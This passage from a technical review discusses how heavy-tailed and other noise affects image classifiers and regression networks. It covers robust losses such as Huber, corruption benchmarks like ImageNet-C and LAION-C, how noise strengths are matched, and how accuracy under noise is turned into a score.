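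With Gaussian noise, both classifiers reach a flip rate of 2.3% at a standard deviation of 0.25. With Cauchy noise, the one-pixel classifier reaches that rate at a dispersion of 0.036 and the evenly weighted one at 0.00065, about a sixth of a grey level. The same factor of √*d* that gave a linear classifier its tolerance of Gaussian noise reduces the evenly weighted classifier's tolerance of Cauchy noise.

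The penalty depends on the errors being independent. If each image instead gets one random scale, which multiplies Gaussian noise on all its pixels, a suitable distribution of scales still makes the error on any one pixel exactly Cauchy. Within a given image, though, the errors are Gaussian and cancel as before, so at γ = 0.01 the flip rate is 0.6% however the weights are spread. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) uses a shared random scale of this kind in its mathematical analysis of heavy-tailed data. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data*, argue that independent extremes are far more realistic for communication and imaging, where local interference affects only a few values. A description such as "Cauchy noise with dispersion 0.01" is therefore incomplete,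 because it fits both cases and their flip rates differ by a factor of about 40.

### Student-t noise and the threshold at two

The Student-t distribution is another common model of heavy-tailed noise. Its density is proportional to (1 + *x*²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The probability of a value larger than *x* falls as *x*^(−ν) for large *x*. The distribution is Cauchy when ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν grows.

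Unlike α, ν can exceed 2, which makes the variance finite. Sums of such errors approach a Gaussian, although individual errors can still be large. With ν = 3 and a scale of 0.01, spreading the weights evenly again helps, reducing label flips from about one in 110,000 draws for a one-pixel classifier to about one in 6 million.

The reversal comes from two competing effects. Equal weights divide the influence of each error by √*d*, but they also let any of *d* errors be the large one. With a tail exponent of α, equal weights multiply the chance that a single error is large enough to cause failure by about *d*^(1−α/2). They therefore raise this risk when α is below 2, where the variance is infinite, and lower it when α is above 2. A tail that is heavier than Gaussian but has finite variance may not harm averaging at all.

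### Clipping and impulse noise

Image experiments usually clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so an error of 28 seldom remains. The error on a mid-grey pixel can then be at most 0.5 in either direction. Bounded errors have finite variance, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies and averaging reduces the noise again. The table shows the effect of clipping on a uniformly mid-grey image with equal weights.

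| Cauchy dispersion | Share of pixels clipped | Flips without clipping | Flips with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 27% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 13% | 47% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 49% | 8% |

Even noise that turns every pixel black or white has a standard deviation of only 0.5 per value, which caps the flip rate in this example at about 16%. Clipping therefore changes the corruption model, and a paper that reports only α and γ omits the step that most affects how harmful the noise is.

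The mid-grey image is a favourable case because clipping cuts both tails equally. On black pixels, clipping biases the errors upward, as it does with Gaussian noise. In an all-black image, Cauchy noise of dispersion 0.01 shifts the score of a classifier with equal positive weights by about 1.0, which is twice the distance to the boundary.

Very heavy-tailed noise also leaves little of the image intact. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* reports that clipping affected about a third of the pixel values in its images once α fell below 0.5. The paper considers such results unreliable and uses 0.5 as its lowest setting. That limit must also depend on the dispersion, γ. At γ = 0.283, the value used for the paper's sample images, Cauchy noise (α = 1) already pushes a third of mid-grey pixels out of range. The experimenters did not clip their time series,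 so the noise there kept its infinite variance.

After clipping, heavy-tailed noise looks much like impulse noise, which replaces a chosen share of the values and leaves the rest unchanged. Salt-and-pepper noise is impulse noise that uses only black and white. If it replaces a share *s* of the values in the mid-grey image, the evenly weighted classifier's score has a standard deviation of 0.5√*s*. The flip rate is about 1.3% at *s* = 0.2, close to the rate for clipped Cauchy noise of dispersion 0.1. Unlike impulse noise, Cauchy noise also changes the pixels that stay in range.

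Trained networks can do much worse than this linear example suggests. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) trains image classifiers on clean images and tests them on impulse noise. It reports accuracies above 96% without noise, but the accuracy of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, fell to about 69% at a noise level of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. Finite variance is therefore not enough to make noise harmless. It guarantees cancellation in a weighted sum, but a deep network applies many nonlinear steps before it sums over the whole image.

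Standard tests rarely go beyond bounded or Gaussian noise. *Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes uniform, salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise as the three commonly used types. A network that passes tests with all three still has not been tested on unclipped noise with infinite variance.

### Errors without an average

Heavy-tailed noise affects the choice of score as well as the network. Accuracy can still be estimated reliably, because each answer counts as 0 or 1 however large the input error is. On 10,000 independent test inputs, its standard error is at most half a percentage point for any noise distribution, including Cauchy.

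Squared error, the usual score for networks that predict numbers, can have an infinite average under heavy-tailed input noise. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so as one input value grows far beyond the data, the output eventually follows a straight line with some slope *b*. A very large input error *ε* then moves the prediction by about *bε* and adds about *b*²*ε*² to the squared error. If α is below 2, the average of *ε*² is infinite, and so is the expected squared error unless *b* is zero. A network whose output stays within fixed limits avoids this problem.

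An experimenter can always compute an average from a finite test set, but it means little. If the prediction errors follow a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, the average squared error is typically about 1,400 over 1,000 test inputs and about 140,000 over 100,000. More testing makes the network look worse because a larger sample usually contains a more extreme error. The ranking of two networks tested this way would depend mainly on which one had the largest error by chance.

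Quantiles don't have this problem. The median absolute error in the same example is 1, and 1,000 test inputs are enough to estimate it to within about 0.05. The 95th percentile is 12.7 and the 99th is 63.7, so a few quantiles show both typical performance and the size of rare failures.

Classifiers face a milder version of the problem when researchers score or train them with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. When an answer is badly wrong, this loss grows in proportion to the margin by which the network is wrong. With unclipped Cauchy noise, a ReLU classifier can therefore have an infinite expected cross-entropy even though its accuracy is well defined. Wang and colleagues justified noise augmentation as a way to minimise the average loss over random perturbations, but this justification no longer applies as it stands if that average is infinite.

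Takanami and colleagues study linear regression on independent alpha-stable inputs and show that typical errors and the probability of rare, large errors can fall at different rates as training data increases. The trained model's prediction error is itself alpha-stable, and its scale depends on the errors in the learned weights through the same kind of α-norm as in the linear classifier above. When the number of training examples per input dimension rises a hundredfold, the typical error falls by a factor of 10 for Gaussian inputs, about 22 for α = 1.5 and 100 for Cauchy inputs. The probability of an error above a fixed large threshold falls a hundredfold for the heavy-tailed inputs, but exponentially for Gaussian inputs.

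Heavy tails speed up learning in this set-up because the labels depend on the extreme input values, and a very large value makes the effect of its weight easy to see. An extreme value from a faulty sensor carries no such information, so the faster rate is not a benefit of noise. Takanami and colleagues derive these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not provide a proof, but their simulations closely match the predicted weight errors.

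### Heavy tails in the training targets

In regression, the noise may also be in the numbers that the network learns to predict. The usual model is

$$Y=f_0(X)+\varepsilon$$

where *f*₀ is the true function, *Y* is the recorded target and *ε* is an error with mean zero. The test measures how far the trained network lies from *f*₀.

When a network is trained with squared loss, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to its residual, the gap between target and prediction. If five measurements of the same quantity are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 60, the constant with the smallest squared loss is their mean, 19.96, which is far from all five.

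The Huber loss limits the pull of large residuals. For a residual *r* and a threshold τ it is

$$\ell_\tau(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\tau\\[2pt] \tau|r|-\tfrac12\tau^2 & |r|>\tau\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss is squared for errors up to τ and grows linearly beyond that, so no example's gradient with respect to the prediction exceeds τ in size. With τ = 1, the constant that best fits the five measurements is 10.2. The loss limits the training signal roughly as clipping limits a pixel value, and it has a similar drawback. If the noise is asymmetric, the threshold cuts more from one tail than from the other, which biases the estimate. A larger τ reduces this bias but gives outliers more influence.

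Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, analyse this trade-off for noise whose *p*-th moment is finite, with *p* at least 2. Apart from a term for imperfect optimisation, their error bound has three parts. The first is the approximation error, which measures how closely the best network of the chosen size could match *f*₀. The second is the bias from the Huber loss, which is of order 1/τ^(p−1). The third is the stochastic error, which comes from the limited sample and grows with √τ until it reaches the level for squared loss.

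The resulting rates depend on the smoothness of *f*₀ relative to its dimension, written γ\* (unrelated to the dispersion γ). If *f*₀ is a composition of simpler functions, the hardest of these components determines γ\*. With *n* training examples, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the error shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{\gamma^*\nu}{2\gamma^*+\nu}},\qquad \nu=\begin{cases}1-\frac1p & \text{squared loss}\\[2pt] 1-\frac1{2p-1} & \text{Huber loss with well-chosen }\tau\\[2pt] 1 & \text{squared loss, Gaussian-like noise}\end{cases}$$

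For γ\* = 1, these exponents translate into the following amounts of additional data.

| Highest finite moment of the noise | Data needed to halve the error, squared loss | Data needed to halve the error, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2 | 32 times as much | 16 times |
| *p* = 3 | 16 times | 11 times |
| *p* = 4 | 13 times | 10 times |
| Gaussian-like tails | 8 times | 8 times |

When the noise is asymmetric, the threshold τ must grow with the sample size to achieve the Huber rates, so a fixed default does not achieve them. For *p* = 2 and γ\* = 1, τ should double whenever the sample size increases sixteenfold. When the noise is symmetric, the threshold causes no bias, and Fan and colleagues prove that a fixed τ attains the Gaussian-like rate even if only the average size of the noise is finite.

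They also prove that the rates for asymmetric noise can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors for these methods. The proof constructs a ReLU network that fits outliers with sharp local distortions and has a smaller training loss than *f*₀. A linear model can't produce such distortions, and squared loss and Huber loss share the same rate for linear models when the variance is finite. The flexibility that lets deep networks fit complicated functions also makes them vulnerable to outliers. But the lower bound is for the worst noise distribution, and it shows only that a poor network exists among those with nearly minimal training loss, not that ordinary training would find it.

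Numerical experiments with kernel regression, an alternative to neural networks, give similar results. *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2026) compares the losses in this setting. Under Student-t errors with two degrees of freedom, which have infinite variance, the performance of squared loss deteriorated nearly tenfold, and Huber loss and absolute error performed clearly better. Under Gaussian errors, squared loss was best but only slightly better than Huber loss, so using Huber loss as a precaution seems to sacrifice little performance.

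*Low-Latency Joint Source-Channel Coding with Multiple Constant Curvature Curves* (2026) provides a closer analogue of alpha-stable input noise by testing neural decoders for transmitted signals as α falls from 2 to 1. At α = 1.8, a decoder trained with Huber loss had a smaller percentage drop in signal quality than a standard network, by 5.45 percentage points in one configuration and 1.47 in another. The paper compares complete decoders, so these results don't isolate the effect of the Huber loss.

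### Targets with infinite variance

Fan and colleagues' results for asymmetric noise require finite variance, which excludes every alpha-stable distribution except the Gaussian. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, extend the analysis to noise with a finite moment of some order *m* above 1, which includes alpha-stable noise with α above 1. They prove that for every sufficiently large τ, the probability of a large estimation error falls about as fast as under Gaussian noise. With squared loss, existing bounds on this probability fall only as a power of the error.

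When the variance is infinite, the stochastic error in their bound grows in proportion to τ rather than √τ, so they recommend a more cautious threshold. Balancing this error against the bias gives a total error of order ñ^(−(m−1)/(2m)) for a network of fixed size, where ñ is the sample size adjusted for the network's complexity. Ding and colleagues obtain the same exponent for squared loss in this setting, so the theory supports the Huber loss here mainly as protection against an unlucky training sample. It does not show that the Huber loss learns faster on a typical one.

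Squared loss can perform much worse if the size of the errors varies across inputs. Baraud and Maillard (2025), in *Estimating a regression function under possible heteroscedastic and heavy-tailed errors*, show that estimates based on it may then never converge to the true function, however much data there is, while their alternative estimator converges quickly. Their examples are functions with a known shape, such as increasing or convex ones, not neural networks. Ding and colleagues rule out the most extreme cases by assuming that the same bound on the noise moments holds at every input.

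Cauchy targets have no mean for a network to estimate, but they do have a median. Ding and colleagues show that a ReLU network can be trained to predict the median or another quantile even if the targets have no finite moments, provided that the targets are reasonably dense around that quantile. Predicting the median is therefore safer when targets may be Cauchy-like, though the median usually differs from the mean when the noise is asymmetric.

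Sometimes the goal is to estimate the tail itself. Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, so an analyst can't simply discard the extremes. Even here, *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) finds that a robust loss converges faster than squared loss under heavy-tailed noise and, if properly tuned, performs nearly as well under light-tailed noise.

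### Extreme inputs defeat the Huber loss

The Huber loss caps the residual at τ, but an example's gradient is the capped residual multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to each weight, and that sensitivity can grow with the input. In a linear model, an example with an input value of 10,000 has a gradient 10,000 times as large as one with a value of 1, even when both residuals are capped. Statisticians call such examples leverage points. Heavy-tailed noise on training inputs regularly produces them unless the experimenter clips the values.

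Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, point out that convex robust losses, including absolute error, have a breakdown point of zero in regression problems with leverage points. The breakdown point is the share of bad data a method can withstand before its estimates become arbitrarily wrong, so when it is zero, even a tiny share can ruin the fit.

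One proposed loss gives less weight to examples that are improbable under an assumed error distribution. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, it multiplies the influence of a residual *r* by exp(−β*r*²/2σ²). For β = 0.5, an example one standard deviation from the prediction keeps 78% of its influence, and one five standard deviations away keeps 0.2%. Under the Huber loss, the influence of an extreme target stays constant as its residual grows, whereas under this loss it falls to nearly zero.

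Ghosh and Jana prove that this method attains a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, for every β above 0 and up to 1. The proof applies to a very large sample and the exact minimum of the loss. Their training algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where the loss is locally flat but not necessarily at its minimum. In their simulations and tests on real data, the method was more stable than existing robust losses in most cases.

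## How are the type and strength of the noise chosen?

Researchers usually choose a type of noise because it resembles a real fault, adds variety to a benchmark, keeps the mathematics manageable or sets a minimum standard. Choosing the strength is harder because two kinds of noise can be equally strong by one measure and very unequal by another, so the measure can determine which one looks more harmful.

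### Reasons for choosing a type

A physical noise model is based on the device that produces the noise. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists photon shot noise and amplifier noise among the disturbances in CMOS image sensors, especially in low light. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate photons. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √*N*, so the relative error is 10% at 100 photons and 1% at 10,000. Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation does not reproduce this pattern, because it disturbs bright and dark pixels equally.

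Good physical models exist for only some faults. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses established models for sensor noise and video compression. It defines its own formulas for objects blocking the view and for a re-aimed camera, because no standard ones existed. It calibrates its simulated rain and snow against photographs of real bad weather.

Researchers also choose noise types for mathematical convenience. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi and colleagues used these two families because they allow precise formulas for noise tolerance. The results show how tolerance depends on the number of pixels, but they are not evidence that cameras produce such noise.

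Siedel and colleagues propose barely visible random noise as a minimum requirement, because they argue that a classifier should generalise in line with human perception. They chose the noise strengths by looking at a few sample images, and they acknowledge that an exact threshold of visibility is hard to justify. One of their six test noises for CIFAR images is uniform noise of half-width 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. The requirement is attainable, since on CIFAR-100, training on most kinds of random noise removed the extra errors that such noise causes in an ordinarily trained DenseNet.

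### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the corruptions in ImageNet-C mainly for variety. They used three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur and eight weather and digital effects, and reasoned that improvement across such a varied set should indicate general robustness. They also give everyday causes for the corruptions, such as low light for Gaussian noise, the discrete nature of light for shot noise and bit errors for impulse noise. Each of the 15 types has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern.

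The severity numbers rank the strength of a single corruption, but different corruptions with the same number can differ in difficulty. AlexNet, an older image network with a clean error of 43.5%, had an average error of 92.3% under impulse noise, 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changes in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing each network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption.

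The highest severity may also destroy too much of the image. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to evaluate image representations, omits severity 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable. In its tests of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 upwards, and shot noise from severity 4.

Hendrycks and Dietterich advise researchers not to train on the test corruptions and ask those who do to say so clearly, because a network fitted to them could score well without being able to handle unfamiliar ones. They supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They allow training with other distortions and give uniform noise as an example.

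That exception permits a close substitute for the Gaussian noise that the rule discourages. For a linear classifier that weights thousands of pixels evenly, uniform noise on [−0.1, 0.1] has almost exactly the same effect as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.058. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested uniform noise by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the training data) with stability training, which pushes the network's output on a noisy image towards its output on the clean one. They tried half-widths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all three raised the average error on ImageNet-C. This was one short trial of one method, so uniform noise might still give an advantage in longer or more direct training.

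### Making two kinds of noise equally strong

Suppose a researcher has tested a network with uniform noise on [−0.1, 0.1] and wants Gaussian and Cauchy noise of the same strength.

One way to match Gaussian noise to the uniform noise is to give it the same standard deviation, 0.1/√3, or 0.058. Another is to give it the same median absolute error, the size that half of the errors exceed. This is 0.05 for the uniform noise and 0.674 standard deviations for a Gaussian, so the matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.074. Cauchy noise has no standard deviation, but its median absolute error equals its dispersion γ, so the match is γ = 0.05.

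A researcher might also want each type of noise to have the same maximum error. Gaussian and Cauchy errors have no maximum, but the researcher can match their typical largest error in an image to the limit of the uniform noise. For a limit of 0.1 and an image of 3,072 pixel values, that requires a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.027 or a Cauchy dispersion of 0.000035.

The table applies these matches to the evenly weighted linear classifier, with an image 0.1 from the decision boundary and no clipping. The uniform noise flips the label in 4.2% of draws.

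| Quantity made equal | Gaussian standard deviation | Flips, Gaussian | Cauchy dispersion | Flips, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical largest error in an image | 0.027 | 0.01% | 0.000035 | 0.6% |
| Standard deviation | 0.058 | 4.2% | no match exists | – |
| Median absolute error | 0.074 | 8.9% | 0.05 | 49% |

Depending on how the noise strengths are matched, Gaussian noise can thus look almost harmless, exactly as harmful as uniform noise, or twice as harmful. Cauchy noise looks milder than uniform noise under one matching method and far worse under another.

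When the noise has light tails and the classifier uses many pixels, the standard deviation is the best of these measures, because the spread of a weighted sum depends on it directly. Siedel and colleagues selected their noise strengths on CIFAR by hand so that a standard network would lose a comparable amount of accuracy under each p-norm. The link between standard deviation and spread may explain why the noise at their largest radii has nearly the same standard deviation for every p-norm.

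The median is a workable measure of the strength of unclipped Cauchy noise, but it describes the typical error, and extreme values cause most of the damage. Clipping makes it possible to match by standard deviation again. On a mid-grey pixel, Cauchy noise with γ = 0.0053 has a standard deviation of 0.058 after clipping to the range 0 to 1. This γ is only about a tenth of the value that matches the median. A fair comparison therefore requires stating both the matching rule and whether it was applied before or after clipping.

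### Calibrating on a network or on people

Some researchers set the strength of the noise by how much it lowers a network's accuracy. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, criticise ImageNet-C for basing its severities on visual effect without standardising the effect on classification. They adjusted each perturbation until a standard network lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the resulting mean squared change to the image was 0.02 for adversarial perturbations, 11.79 for Gaussian noise, 18.2 for blur and 602.61 for a wave-like distortion, so matching the perturbations by squared change would have given very different losses of accuracy.

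Noise types calibrated to cause the same accuracy loss in a reference network are guaranteed to be equally difficult only for that network and only at that loss. In the linear example with even weights, Cauchy noise with γ = 0.00024 and the uniform noise both flip the label in 4.2% of draws. For a classifier that uses a single pixel and has the same distance to the boundary, this Cauchy noise flips the label in 0.08% of draws, and the uniform noise never does. The Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.058 still flips it in 4.2%. Likewise, an unusual weakness in a network can make one corruption look mild and another severe.

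Measuring a property of the image avoids dependence on a reference network, but it may miss what makes the image difficult. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests systems that search for people in aerial photographs, checks that an image statistic steadily rises or falls as each corruption becomes more severe. It does not use the statistic to compare different corruptions, which can differ in difficulty even when the statistic is nearly equal. At the highest severity, simulated smoke and dust had nearly identical contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet on one dataset the same detector found 39% of the people through one and 6% through the other.

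Another option is to match the noise by how visible it is to people. A fixed setting does not do this, because the same increase in brightness can reveal objects in a dark photograph and hide them in a bright one. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a computed estimate of how much visual information survives in an altered image. They define the visual change as

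$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

so that 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that all visual information is gone. They draw corruption settings at random, group the resulting images by Δᵥ and average accuracy evenly over the whole range. To check ImageNet-C's coverage, they divided the range into 40 bands and counted a band as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's five fixed settings per corruption left much of the range uncovered.

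Shen and colleagues also tested 7,718 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Different types of noise had similar effects on people but different effects on networks. Equal visibility is therefore a sensible basis for comparing a network with a person, but it does not make two noises equally hard for a network. VIF also applies only to changes in pixel values, so it can't be used to calibrate changes such as rotation.

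Human performance can instead set an upper limit on the noise strength. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) requires a vision system to cope with the range of changes that do not affect human performance, including clearly visible ones. This standard is stricter than Siedel and colleagues' barely visible noise, but it excludes images that people cannot classify.

### Counting similar corruptions twice

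An average over many corruptions can still depend heavily on a few similar ones. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measure similarity by asking whether training on one corruption protects against another. They train three identical networks: *m*₁ with corruption *c*₁ added to half the images in each training batch, *m*₂ with *c*₂ added in the same way, and *s* with clean images only. For each network they compute *R*, its accuracy under a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

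$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 40% of its accuracy under *c*₂. Training on *c*₂ raises this to 90%, and training on *c*₁ raises it to 70%. The first fraction is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the results for *c*₁ are the same, the overlapping score is also 0.6. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and 0 means that training on one corruption doesn't help against the other on average.

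Laugros and colleagues computed the scores for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation accounted for most of the overlap, and the pattern was very similar for two network designs. These eight corruptions make up more than half of the benchmark's average, so a method that helps against them can score well while doing little against the other seven.

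They then compared four published training methods with a standard ResNet-50. They also tested two new corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers the edges of an image with one shade, and "obstruction" covers a random square. The table gives the change in error, scaled so that AlexNet's error is 100. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Training method | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
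|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIN+IN (repainted and ordinary images) | −10 | −5 | +3 | +6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple transformations) | −15 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| ANT (learned noise) | −21 | −5 | +5 | +8 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made inside a network) | −22 | −10 | +7 | +9 |

All four methods improved results on ImageNet-C, but three made the network worse at handling covered edges and squares. Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the benchmark's imbalance, since researchers used ImageNet-C to judge several of these methods. Alternatively, noise and blur could be easier to fix through training, and four methods are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

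Overlap between corruption types can be justified, because Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs. A benchmark for a night-vision camera, for example, should perhaps count noise several times. But ImageNet-C weights its 15 types equally rather than by any count of real faults, so its average reflects how many versions of each fault the designers included.

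Shen and colleagues' finding that networks react differently to different noises is compatible with the strong overlap, because the two studies measure different things. Training on Gaussian noise can also protect against impulse noise even if impulse noise remains more harmful when both are equally visible.

### Testing on unusual corruptions

A network may have trained on images similar to the test corruptions even if the corruptions themselves were kept out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images overlaid with shifted or otherwise transformed copies of themselves. The networks became much better at handling motion blur, which was not in their training, because the overlaid copies look blurred. Mintun and colleagues also measured the distance between each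 corruption and the nearest training transformation, by comparing the average change each causes in a trained network's internal features. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error rose fairly consistently with this distance (a rank correlation above 0.6).

ImageNet-C-bar consists of the 10 corruptions, out of 30 new candidates, that were least similar to ImageNet-C's in a feature space. Their severities were set so that a reference network with standard training had about the same average error on both benchmarks (57.7% and 58.1%). This calibrates only the overall average. The same network's error on individual corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar ranged from 32% to 85%.

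Every augmentation method tested had a higher error on the new benchmark. The increase was only 0.7 points for AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image transformations. For Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches, error rose from 49.3% to 56.6%, and its advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix kept an advantage of 5.3 points. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

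The results still depend on which ten corruptions the benchmark includes. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, close to the 57.4% for standard training. The distance measure is also imperfect, since one of the selected corruptions is a noise that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar to impulse noise.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C*, which introduces a newer benchmark, that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on web images under unfamiliar conditions, because those images already include noise, blur and compression. They replaced its corruptions with six highly artificial ones, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves pictures, or cutting it into bent vertical strips. They kept five strengths but calibrated them to range from nearly perfect performance down to chance.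 At the highest strength, either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess.

At such strengths, a model might score low only because the image no longer contains the information needed to classify it. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a large model on the distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tile mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with picture stickers. This means that much of the information remained, although they suspect that the model used cues that people would not.

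LAION-C is better suited than ImageNet-C to testing how a web-trained model handles distortions it has never seen. But a hospital with a noisy scanner only needs to know whether the network can read noisy scans, not whether it learned to do so from earlier exposure to noise. Neither benchmark includes uniform or unclipped heavy-tailed noise, so anyone concerned about those has to test them separately.

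### Storage and preprocessing

The same noise setting can give different results depending on how the experimenter stores the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues compared these files with images that they corrupted in memory and passed directly to the network. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets, but an Inception v3 network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate at the highest severity of Gaussian noise in memory and only 10% accurate on the released files.

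Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, storage also changed the comparison between training methods:

| Inception v3 training | Accuracy, noise added in memory | Accuracy, released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Noise training gave an advantage of 27 points when the noise was added in memory, but less than 4 points on the compressed files. JPEG compression discards some fine detail within small blocks of the image, which makes the errors in neighbouring pixels correlated. The network had trained on independent errors, and the benefit evidently did not extend to these slightly altered ones. Comparing one network's score on the files with another's in memory could therefore reflect differences in storage more than in training. Mintun and colleagues applied all their corruptions in memory for this reason.

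Other routine steps also change the noise. Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Saving to 8 bits rounds every value to the nearest grey level, which erases uniform noise of half-width below 0.002 if the original was already an 8-bit image. Many pipelines divide pixel values by a typical standard deviation of about 0.225 before passing them to the network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added after that step is equivalent to about 0.023 on the original scale from 0 to 1.

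AegisBench addresses some of these problems in its specification. It scales blur lengths and similar settings to the size of the image, and it derives the random numbers from the image's identifier, the corruption and the severity, so other researchers can regenerate exactly the same corrupted test set from the original photographs.

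## How is the loss of accuracy turned into a score?

Researchers usually condense an accuracy-severity curve, the plot of a network's accuracy against noise strength, into one number. Different methods of doing this can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, mostly because they treat clean accuracy differently.

### Scores from a single curve

Suppose researchers test two image networks under uniform noise of increasing half-width and get these accuracies:

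| Half-width of the noise | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 86% | 79% |
| 0.15 | 79% | 74% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 68% |

The simplest score is accuracy at one severity. At a half-width of 0.20, A is slightly better, with 70% accuracy to B's 68%. B loses less accuracy, however, by two measures that compare these figures with clean accuracy. The absolute drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under noise, is 25 points for A and 17 for B. The share of accuracy retained, which is accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, is 74% for A and 80% for B. Laugros and colleagues used this ratio in their overlapping score.

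The area under the accuracy curve uses every measured severity, and dividing it by the range of severities gives the average accuracy. If straight lines join the measured points, the average from 0 to 0.20 is 84.9% for A and 78.1% for B. This average depends on the range and scale of the horizontal axis. Extending the range to noise so strong that both networks only guess would shrink the gap between their averages, and plotting accuracy against the variance of the noise would give strong noise more weight. When two curves cross, the network with the larger area can be less accurate at the noise levels that matter.

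A researcher can also fix a loss of accuracy and find the noise severity that causes it. Network A loses 10 points at a half-width of about 0.107, and B at 0.140. But if the application requires at least 75% accuracy, A tolerates noise up to about 0.172 and B only up to 0.140. This kind of score is easy to use because an engineer can compare the noise level with the known error of a sensor.

| Score | Network A | Network B | Better network |
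|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.20 | 70% | 68% | A |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 0.20 | 84.9% | 78.1% | A |
| Half-width at which accuracy reaches 75% | 0.172 | 0.140 | A |
| Absolute drop at 0.20 | 25 points | 17 points | B |
| Share of accuracy retained at 0.20 | 74% | 80% | B |
| Half-width at which 10 points are lost | 0.107 | 0.140 | B |
| Error at 0.20 as a multiple of clean error | 6.0 | 2.1 | B |

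A is the better choice for practical use because it is more accurate at every noise level in the test. The scores that favour B measure how sensitive each network is to noise, which is useful when studying why networks fail. But low clean accuracy makes it easier to do well on these scores, and the network that labels every photograph "toucan" would beat both A and B on all four.

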